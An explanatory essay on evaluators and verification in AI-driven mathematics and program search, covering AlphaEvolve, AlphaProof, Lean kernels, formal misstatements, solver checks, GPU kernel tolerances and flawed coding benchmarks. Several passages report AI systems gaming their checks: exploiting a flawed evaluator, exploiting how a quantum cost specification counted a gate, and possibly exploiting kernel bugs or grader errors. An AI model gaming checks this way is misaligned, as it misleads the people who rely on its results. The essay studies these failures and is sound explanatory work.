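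Greater precision doesn't help if the evaluator's method is wrong. In one test, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for the smallest possible share of triangles in a network for each share of connections. Each candidate supplied 100 networks, each plotted as a point on a graph. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and gave higher scores for smaller areas underneath. But the true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it, through combinations that no network achieves. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. The researchers noticed because the area was smaller than the proven minimum, which would have been unknown in an open problem. They replaced the straight lines with limits that provably hold between the points, and the search then converged on the right curve.

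Georgiev and colleagues wrote evaluators in rational arithmetic, which stores numbers as exact fractions, for two problems related to sphere packing. For one of them, they also tried a floating-point version, which was faster but could be exploited by candidates. For spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere where certain polynomials have the same average as over the whole sphere, they instead accepted any configuration with an error below 10⁻⁸. Proving that an exact design exists near each of these would take a further computation, for example with interval methods, which they left to future work.

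### Bounds from one side

A construction shows what is possible, but proving that nothing better exists requires an argument about all possible objects. For cap sets in two dimensions, the argument starts by supposing that a cap set has five points. The grid splits into three parallel lines, each with at most two of the points, so one line must hold exactly one point, P. The other four points lie on the three other lines through P, so one of these lines must hold two of them. That line then contains three points of the set, which a cap set does not allow, so the maximum is four. This argument rules out all 126 possible five-point sets, whereas the check on the four-point set concerned only that set.

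In harder problems, the upper and lower bounds can remain far apart. Georgiev and colleagues list 868 as the best upper bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions, where the lower bound is 593. They had no way to use AlphaEvolve to prove strong upper bounds. For the first autocorrelation inequality, the best lower bound they give for C is 1.28.

As with the packing of 11 hexagons, a search's scores don't show whether a better result is possible while the gap is open. One of the 67 problems is to write 1 × 2 × … × N as a product of N whole numbers, with the smallest of them as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached 59 for N = 200 and 89 for N = 300. Integer programming, a separate method, later proved that the best possible values are 59 and 90, but AlphaEvolve's scores hadn't shown that only the second result could be improved.

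Records set by automated search can also be beaten soon afterward. On a problem that compares the number of sums and differences two sets of numbers can have, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584. Mathematicians then reached 1.1731 with methods closer to the original ones. On the second autocorrelation inequality, a quick AlphaEvolve run raised the lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962, and other researchers reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and it arrived at gradient-based methods too and reached 0.961.

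Sometimes a theorem turns proving a limit on all constructions into a search for another object. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies proved that any function with certain properties gives an upper bound on how densely spheres can fill space, so an evaluator can score functions by the bounds they give. AlphaEvolve improved on Cohn and Elkies's original bounds in higher dimensions but did not beat the best known ones.

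### How much of AI's mathematics consists of constructions?

By late 2026, AI was solving open problems that had nothing to do with record-breaking objects. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models. Even so, AI may succeed mainly where one checkable object settles the question. A counterexample is such an object, because a single exception refutes a general claim with no further proof needed.

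AI now accounts for most new solutions to prominent open problems. In 2026, AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88 of the top 300 problems in djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), while people alone resolved seven, according to totals quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026). The totals don't separate these results by type.

In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 78 of the results (21%) were counterexamples and most of the rest were general proofs.

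These figures are a limited test because they describe only the successes, and OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems. If very few of those had counterexamples, 78 could reflect a particular strength at finding them. Counterexamples are also only one kind of construction. Raising a kissing number from 592 to 593 does not resolve a famous problem, so a count of resolved problems omits it, along with most of what AlphaEvolve achieved on the 67 problems.

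Still, most of the results in OpenAI's release are general arguments, which this kind of search can't find by improving an object step by step. One proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Checking finitely many zeros couldn't prove this, because there are infinitely many. The proof is 199 pages long, and Leech and colleagues note that it also exists in a formal version that a computer can check.

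## What can a formal proof checker guarantee?

A program can check a cap set pair by pair, but a general theorem covers infinitely many cases, so the program has to check the proof instead. It can do this if the proof is written in a formal language, where every step must follow from fixed rules. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, and over 700 people have since contributed to its library, Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

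### From statement to verdict

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```lean
theorem swap_and (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any propositions A and B, if "A and B" is true, then so is "B and A". The second line is the proof. In Lean's logic every proposition is a type, much as "integer" is a type in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of A ∧ B is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B. The second line is a function that takes such a pair, h, and returns its parts in the opposite order. If it returned the pair unchanged, its type would be A ∧ B → A ∧ B, which doesn't match the first line, so Lean would reject it.

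The function on the second line is a *proof term*. Terms for serious theorems are enormous, so people and AI systems usually write *tactics* instead, which are commands such as "split this goal into two" or "simplify" that Lean uses to build the term. Lean's *kernel*, a comparatively small program, then computes the finished term's type and compares it with the statement. The tactics may contain bugs, and a language model may have guessed which ones to use, but neither matters if the kernel is correct.

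A proof may also rely on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Of the three standard axioms, one treats two propositions as equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty type, and the third lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. An unfinished proof can contain the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean records as an extra axiom that proves anything. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those in imported files.

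Acceptance therefore means, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, that the kernel has accepted a proof of the formal statement that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Running the check again gives the same result. Checking is usually quick, but very large proofs can need a lot of computing power. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that the blogger's own machine quickly ran out of memory when compiling the proof. It compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

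### How AlphaProof learns from the checker

A pass/fail verdict gives a learning system little information when a problem is hard. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes a simple way to train on such verdicts. The model writes a group of proofs of the same theorem, Lean checks each one, and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. If a model could prove a theorem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 would contain a success only about 1.6% of the time.

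AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, gets more information from the same checker. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it builds proofs one tactic at a time. Given the current hypotheses and goals, a neural network proposes several tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains. Lean runs each tactic and returns either an error or the new list of goals. A tree search then concentrates on the branches that look closest to completion.

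Each tactic subtracts one point, so a proof of 12 tactics scores −12 and a shorter proof scores higher. Failed attempts have no finished proof to measure, so proof length can't rank them directly. But the network learns from finished proofs to predict how many steps are left, and the search can apply that prediction to unfinished ones. The prediction supplies the score for partial proofs that Romera-Paredes and colleagues lacked when they put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope. A wrong prediction wastes computing time but can't make the kernel accept an invalid proof.

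Many tactics split a goal into subgoals, each of which Lean can check separately. AlphaProof scores a split by its longest branch. Suppose one split leaves subgoals that need 3 and 10 more tactics, and another leaves subgoals that need 6 and 7. Both proofs contain 14 tactics, counting the split itself, but the first scores −11 and the second −8. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule to encourage the system to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

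AlphaProof also needed many problems to practise on. A language model translated about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Many translations may have changed the meaning of the original problem, but this did little harm in training because Lean can still check a proof or disproof of a mistranslated problem.

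For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates variants of the target, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those. It can solve some of the variants and learn from them before it can solve the original problem. The table shows how often it solved past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Computing time is in hours or days on one TPU, Google's AI chip.

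| Method | Average computing time per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after training for two to three days on variants of each one. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was in the silver-medal range. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics. On past IMO problems, AlphaProof solved 75.7% in number theory but only 20.3% in combinatorics when it trained on variants. The proof checker's kernel is equally exact in both subjects, so the gap must come from something else, such as the training material or the kinds of argument the problems require.

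### Proving the wrong statement

Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Xena gives an example of a plausible attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An AI system asked to prove or disprove it could return a valid disproof in a line or two, but that wouldn't settle whether Fermat's theorem is true.

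A mistake can also make a hard problem trivial. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with such a difference, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks on a public verification site accepted the proof. In a separate test of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 gave the right total for only one.

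An expert could spot either mistake by reading a few lines. Other theorems need definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. As of November 2026, Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the theorem's 26 exceptional groups. In Xena's view, the best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded. A wrong definition would often make such a precise theorem false, and so impossible to prove. This reasoning is weaker for a statement like Karazoupis's, where the mistake makes the proof easier.

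Sometimes the formal theorem is correct but isn't the one readers care about. Of 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, Xena found about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't said the code proved every headline result.

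A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is meant to formalise. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors instead and returned a valid proof of the same statement, which showed that the statement was true but not that the user's argument was correct.

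Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite in finite time. One estimate in OpenAI's paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. The formal theorem still holds, but readers who want to reuse the paper's stronger estimate have to check it themselves.

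*Comparator* is the main tool for stopping an AI system from proving a different statement from the one it was given. It resembles a checker that Rute (2025) proposed on a Lean discussion forum. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file that contains the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the AI system submits its solution separately. Comparator checks that the two statements match, including all the definitions they use, and that the solution uses only permitted axioms. If the challenge file misstates the problem, comparator will still accept a proof of the misstated version.

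Outside mathematics, people also have to decide whether the assumptions describe the world. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026), AI agents used Lean proofs to answer four scientific questions, such as how long a cup of coffee takes to cool. The proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, but a researcher read only the 16 to 97 lines containing the assumptions and conclusions and left the rest to Lean. Lean could confirm that the cooling time followed from the assumed rate of heat loss, but the researcher had to judge whether that rate was realistic.

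### Bugs in the kernel

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers generated by a simple rule. He had produced the proof with AI assistance, and it had no gaps marked `sorry`. Both the Lean kernel and nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently, accepted it, but it was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check certain arguments in some complicated type definitions. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any theorem follows.

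Nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one. Its developers had already fixed it, but Kumar's proof passed a week-old version of Nanoda. Comparator offered no protection either, according to the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

The episode reopened an argument about how much independent checkers help. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case of one catching an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that a cybersecurity AI from OpenAI had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Those cases show that the two programs often have different bugs, but they came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often a second checker would catch a false proof in normal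 use.

Lean can also display a false verdict without a kernel bug. A flaw in a function for cutting up text made Lean mark a nonsensical proof as checked. The security company Trail of Bits found the flaw with GPT-5.6 and described it in September 2026 in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*.

These bugs matter more for automated search than for a mathematician writing an honest proof. A mathematician is unlikely to stumble on the strange definitions in Kumar's proof, but a system rewarded for acceptance may find them. Lean's manual therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones, and recommends checking them with comparator and several kernels. A false proof would then need to exploit a flaw in every kernel, or in comparator itself.

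### Training, search and acceptance

OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, about 45% of them with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Xena attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the three had Lean code. One sign error is too little evidence to compare the reliability of manuscripts with and without Lean code.

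How OpenAI's model found these results is a stronger challenge to the idea that discovery depends on evaluators. In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model received most of its roughly 4,000 problems as a single prompt each. Nobody built a separate evaluator for each problem and ran thousands of candidates through it. The implications are clearer if we separate three uses of an evaluator, which place different demands on it.

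| Use | How often it runs | What it needs most | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | millions of times, across many problems | low cost and few false passes | a faithful translation of each problem |
| Guiding a search | once per candidate or step, on one problem | low cost and a graded score | exact scores for unfinished work, if a final check follows |
| Accepting a result | once or a few times per result | exactness and the right statement | speed and a graded score |

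AlphaProof used Lean for search, acceptance and training. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve used their evaluators for search and usually for acceptance, but did not train the model on the scores. OpenAI's use of single prompts is evidence that its search didn't need a purpose-built evaluator. A model can try and discard many ideas before answering, and may judge them by its own reasoning. The prompts alone don't rule out that OpenAI's model also ran calculations or called Lean.

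A model that can prove a new theorem without an evaluator may have learned to do so from millions of checked answers to earlier problems. The checks don't all have to be exact, though. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes training in two stages. The first rewards a model for final answers that match a reference. The second uses another language model to grade whole proofs, because a correct answer can hide gaps in the reasoning. This grader can assess proofs that nobody has translated into Lean, but it takes more computation than matching answers and makes mistakes that the model can learn to exploit. The example weakens the case that training needs an exact proof checker, although the first stage still relies on answers that are easy to check.

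It has become much easier to have a proof formally checked before accepting it. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about packing spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's system generated its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Researchers can therefore find a proof without Lean and ask an AI to formalise it afterwards. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort of this kind but warn that a hasty one could do lasting damage.

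In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any smooth four-dimensional space with the same overall shape as a sphere can also be matched to the standard sphere smoothly, without creases or corners. Recognising an exception is much harder than checking a kissing configuration, because the proof must rule out infinitely many possible smooth matches with the standard sphere. An evaluator like the one for circle packing could not do this by measuring a proposed space.

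Lean could check the proof, and the statement is unusually easy to inspect. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) traces the statement to a version of the conjecture already in Mathlib. OpenAI's Lean files contain 327,902 lines, but a reader needs only the short statement and the standard definitions behind it to understand what the theorem means. OpenAI's settings for comparator permit only the three standard axioms, but they leave nanoda, an independent proof checker, switched off.

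The formal proof establishes that one exception exists. OpenAI's six accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many, but the Lean theorem does not cover that result (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026). The lead paper also uses a different argument from the Lean proof to reach its exception, with methods that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped develop. That argument had no Lean proof when Morrison, in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), joked that it might therefore be "nonsense" and invited readers to have their own AIs formalise it.

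## How is a machine-found program shown to be correct?

One check can establish whether a cap set is valid, but a program has to work on every input it will receive, and there are usually far too many to test. An evaluator that measured only speed would favour programs that skip required computation, so it has to test correctness too. The available methods differ in how strongly they guarantee correctness, and the table lists them from weakest to strongest.

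| Method | What a pass establishes | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example tests | right answers on the chosen inputs | writing the tests | every other input |
| Random and differential tests | a low failure rate on inputs drawn the same way | many runs, often of a trusted reference program too | rare inputs |
| Exhaustive tests | right answers on every input in a bounded range | doubles with each extra bit of input | inputs outside the range |
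| Equivalence checking with a logic solver | the same output as a reference program on every input | solver time, which can grow out of control | mistakes in the reference or in the model of the machine |
| Proof against a specification | the specified property, for every input | writing the specification and finding the proof | whatever the specification omits or gets wrong |

### Examples and random tests

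Someone who writes example tests picks some inputs, works out the right answers and compares them with the program's output. The tests take little compute to run and can include inputs that often cause trouble, such as zero or an empty list. A search can also use the share of tests passed as a score. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score of 0.8 for a candidate that passes four of five tests, although a final result still has to pass all five.

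Random tests can put a statistical limit on how often a program fails. If a program fails on a share p of inputs, it passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this probability drops to 5% when p is about 0.003. So if a program passes 1,000 random tests, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 0.3% of inputs. In general the limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.0003% takes about a million tests.

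This bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. A sorting program that crashes on repeated numbers could pass a million tests on lists of random decimals, which rarely contain a repeat.

A search can also invalidate the bound by trying many candidates. Suppose it tests 10,000 programs that each fail on 0.5% of inputs. Each has a 0.67% chance of passing 1,000 random tests, so about 67 should pass even though their failure rate exceeds the bound. Running the search's final choice on 1,000 fresh inputs fixes this.

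Differential testing compares a candidate with a trusted program on the same inputs, so nobody has to work out the right answers. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) used it to check a Lean port of CompCert, a C compiler with a formal correctness proof. Coding agents had written the port in six weeks. Across 20,279 C programs, all 359,937 comparable pairs of intermediate results were identical. The paper warns that this total overstates the evidence, because six of the nine compiler stages do nothing at the lowest optimisation level. The programs also rarely use some C features, such as function pointers, so they are a weak test of those.

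### Checking the answer instead of the program

For some tasks, checking each answer is easier than verifying the program that produced it. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a matrix product without redoing the multiplication. Suppose a program returns C as the product of two n×n matrices A and B. The checker picks a random vector r, with each entry 0 or 1, and computes A(Br) and Cr. If C is correct, the two vectors are always equal.

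Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the claimed product C has 51 in place of 50. For r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the check finds the error. For r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the check misses it.

A wrong answer passes the check for at most half of the possible vectors r. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. That entry contributes to row i of Dr only if the jth entry of r is 1. With the rest of r fixed, switching the jth entry between 0 and 1 therefore changes row i of Dr, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. The probability that a wrong answer passes the check for twenty independent vectors is at most 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

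Checking each random vector takes about 3n² multiplications, while standard matrix multiplication takes n³. For n = 4,096, checking twenty vectors takes about 1 billion multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the full product. The error bound holds for any matrices because it depends only on the random choice of vectors. But the check covers only the product being tested. It also needs exact arithmetic, because rounding can make the two sides differ even when C is as accurate as it should be.

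*Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (2026) builds answer checking into evolutionary program search. The user writes a formal specification of a valid solution, and a solver checks every output of every candidate against it and reports which parts of the specification a wrong output violates. Passing these checks doesn't prove that a program will be right on the next input, but users can keep running the check after the search ends and discard any wrong answer.

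### Exhaustive tests and logic solvers

A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. A computer that tests a billion per second can try them all in under five seconds. Testing every input to a function of two such numbers would take the same computer about 585 years.

Mathematics can sometimes reduce the number of tests needed to show that a program is correct. A sorting network, for example, is a fixed sequence of steps that each compare the items in two positions and swap them if they are out of order. If a network sorts every list of zeros and ones of a given length, a theorem guarantees that it sorts every list of that length. Checking a network for 16 items therefore needs 65,536 tests instead of one for each of about 21 trillion orderings.

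Logic solvers can check a program over a huge range of inputs without running it. A well-known trick tests whether a 32-bit number x is a power of two by checking whether x & (x − 1) is 0, where & keeps only the bits that are 1 in both numbers. For 8, which is 1000 in binary, 7 is 0111 and the result is 0. For 12 the result is 8, so the test correctly rejects it. But the result is also 0 for x = 0, which isn't a power of two. A thousand random tests have about one chance in 4.3 million of including that input.

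A solver treats the 32 bits of x as unknowns, turns the trick and a slower, reliable program into logical formulas, and searches for bits that make their outputs differ. Here it would return x = 0. If no such input exists, the solver can prove that the two programs always agree. Solvers rule out large groups of inputs at a time, but they fail on some formulas, particularly those with a lot of multiplication. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent.

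Chip designers have long relied on checks of this kind, since they can't patch a circuit after manufacture. When AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, Google DeepMind required verification that the new circuit still computed the same function.

### Superoptimisation

Researchers combined search with equivalence checking decades before language models. A superoptimiser searches for the shortest or fastest program that does exactly what a given program does, whereas an ordinary compiler applies a fixed set of improvements. Alexia Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) tried every sequence of machine instructions for a Motorola processor, shortest first. Fully comparing each sequence with the original program by logic was too slow, so Massalin ran the sequences on a few inputs, which eliminated nearly all the wrong ones. One program found this way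 computes the sign of a number in four instructions, without jumps. The method worked only for very short programs because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length.

STOKE, which Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken introduced in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2013), replaced the complete enumeration with random changes. It scored each version on estimated speed and the number of wrong output bits in a set of tests. It sometimes accepted a change that lowered the score, which helped it escape dead ends. Once a version passed every test, a solver looked for an input on which it differed from the original, and STOKE added any such input to the tests. On a multiplication routine used in encryption, STOKE's code ran 1.6 times as fast as the gcc compiler's best output.

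The graded tests ran fast enough to guide millions of steps, and the exact check ran only on the few versions that passed them. But the original STOKE was limited to code without loops and needed a reference program whose outputs were all correct.

### Why GPU code resists exact comparison

Sharma and Aiken later worked on GPU kernels, where requiring identical output is usually too strict. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't store the next whole number. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding 2 gives 16,777,218. Fast kernels divide a sum among many threads and combine the parts in a new order, which can change the result. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* that an optimised kernel almost never matches its reference bit for bit.

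Most tests therefore allow some error. The usual rule, which *MKEvolve* (2026) sets out, accepts an output if

|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|,

where atol and rtol are fixed in advance. Suppose both are 0.01 and the kernel computes softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For 10,000 similar numbers, each share is about 0.0001, so a kernel that returned nothing but zeros would pass. In a longer computation, later steps can also partly absorb an error from an earlier one.

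*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) examined a collection of kernels that had already been accepted as correct and found that 39.5% were wrong under any tolerance, for example because they crashed or gave a different answer on each run. Counting errors that depend on the tolerance raised the figure to 62.1%. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) proposes calculating a separate error limit for each input, since a single tolerance loose enough for the hardest inputs hides mistakes on easier ones.

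Driscoll and colleagues' checker, Volta, avoids rounding by treating all values as real numbers. It runs both kernels on symbols and compares the resulting formulas, taking less than three minutes on every benchmark. In softmax, for example, the plain formula divides e^x for each number x by the sum of all such terms. A faster version first subtracts the largest input, M, from every x. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(−M), so the formulas are equal. But formulas that are equal over the real numbers can behave differently on a computer. In 32-bit arithmetic, e^100 is too large to store, so the plain version fails on an input of 100 while the other works.

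*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) proves equivalence in Lean, also with exact arithmetic. Its example is a 300-line kernel that lacks one barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for each other. The kernel can pass every test on a particular GPU because its threads happen to run in a safe order there, but nothing guarantees that order. LARK rejected all 42 deliberately broken kernels and verified nine of ten adapted from widely used software. Each of those nine proofs took between 62 million and 529 million input tokens, which is practical for a final result but not for thousands of candidates.

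In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) keep the 32-bit arithmetic in their proofs, which exposed a bug in a kernel meant to replace negative numbers with zero. Floating-point formats have a negative zero, which doesn't count as less than zero, so the kernel returned it unchanged while the reference returned ordinary zero. With Claude Opus 5, their system proved equivalence on all 30 problems, though only 22 kernels also passed a separate check of thread safety. The proofs treat the order of addition as part of the specification, so they exclude the reorderings that make many kernels fast, but Browne and colleagues weren't trying to produce fast kernels.

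### Several partial checks on a physics simulator

Geant4 is a toolkit that physicists use to simulate particles passing through matter. In *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) used evolutionary program search to translate two Geant4 functions from ordinary processors to GPUs. They could not prove complete equivalence, so they combined narrower checks. Lean proofs established that the GPU processes each input exactly once and with the right sequence of random numbers. Other tools tested whether outputs matched within a tolerance and whether conservation laws held, and checked for memory errors.

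When a candidate failed, the system could record a *certificate* listing the conflicting choices, the requirement they violated and the evidence. It then blocked any candidate that repeated the conflict, even if the language model kept proposing it. In a comparison that varied only settings for running the code, certificates raised the share of proposals that passed the required checks from 55% to 90%. The shares of proposals in that comparison are all multiples of 5%, which would fit a sample of only 20 proposals on each side. The best speed gain rose only from 66.5% to 68.6%, so certificates mainly reduced wasted attempts.

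The finished functions ran 13.78 and 23.54 times as fast as the originals, but Jha and colleagues did not measure how much faster a whole simulation would run. They state that acceptance means passing these checks within their limits.

### Proofs for programs that nobody can run

Large quantum programs cannot be tested, because today's quantum computers are too small to run them and ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted programs. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues therefore had Google DeepMind's agents prove each program correct in Lean.

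Researchers write a specification that states what the program must do and how to calculate its resource use, with gaps for the program and the proofs. Teams of agents fill the gaps, and a separate verifier checks that they haven't altered the specification. Resource use is the number of error-corrected qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, an especially resource-intensive operation. Every accepted program has a proven figure for resource use, so the agents can try to lower that figure as well as pass the check.

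| Problem | Best earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the arcsine function | more than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | more than 290 times |
| Energy loss of particles in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Motion of a light-driven molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22 times |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49 times |

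The largest gain, for arcsine, came mostly without formal proof. The agents first searched among restricted programs that an ordinary computer can test in seconds, and this reduced the cost to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 260 times lower than the earlier figure. Proofs then let them use a wider set of operations and reduce the cost by another 11%. The other three problems involve hundreds or thousands of qubits, and Shirobokov and colleagues consider formal proof essential for them.

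The proofs also let the teams reuse each other's programs without reading them. About 39% of the cost reduction on the three scientific problems came from ideas that passed between teams. The specifications still needed human attention. In one case, agents lowered the cost without improving the circuit by exploiting how a specification counted a certain gate, and the specification had to be revised.

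### Tests that reject correct programs

A check can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

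In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests checked for details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the problem description, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fix, but its tests came from a code change that made three.

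OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. But a model that solved all 500 problems except the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Some models passed flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case it used the project's later release notes in its reasoning to guess a parameter that the hidden tests required.

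OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little that incomplete fixes pass.

Wrongly rejecting an occasional candidate usually wastes only some computing time, because the model can propose something similar later. A test that rejects every program of a certain kind does more harm, because the search then can't find any of them. Proof-based checks can do this too. LARK rejected its tenth production kernel because two threads could use the same memory cell at once, even though the program discards the value it reads there. When Claude Opus 5 first repaired its negative-zero bug, the new kernel matched the reference on every input, but Browne and colleagues'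 system rejected it because the automated prover couldn't show that the two were equal.

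## What happens when the score is noisy or depends on the machine?

Many searches look for faster programs, so the evaluator has to time each candidate. Running time varies slightly between runs, even for the same code on the same machine. A 2% error hardly matters when timing a single program, but it matters much more when a search times a thousand programs and keeps the fastest, because the fastest reading tends to come from a lucky run.

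### The optimizer's curse

Suppose 1,000 candidates all run at the same speed, and each speed measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2%. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the candidate with the highest measured speed will look about 3.24 × 2% ≈ 6.5% faster than it is.

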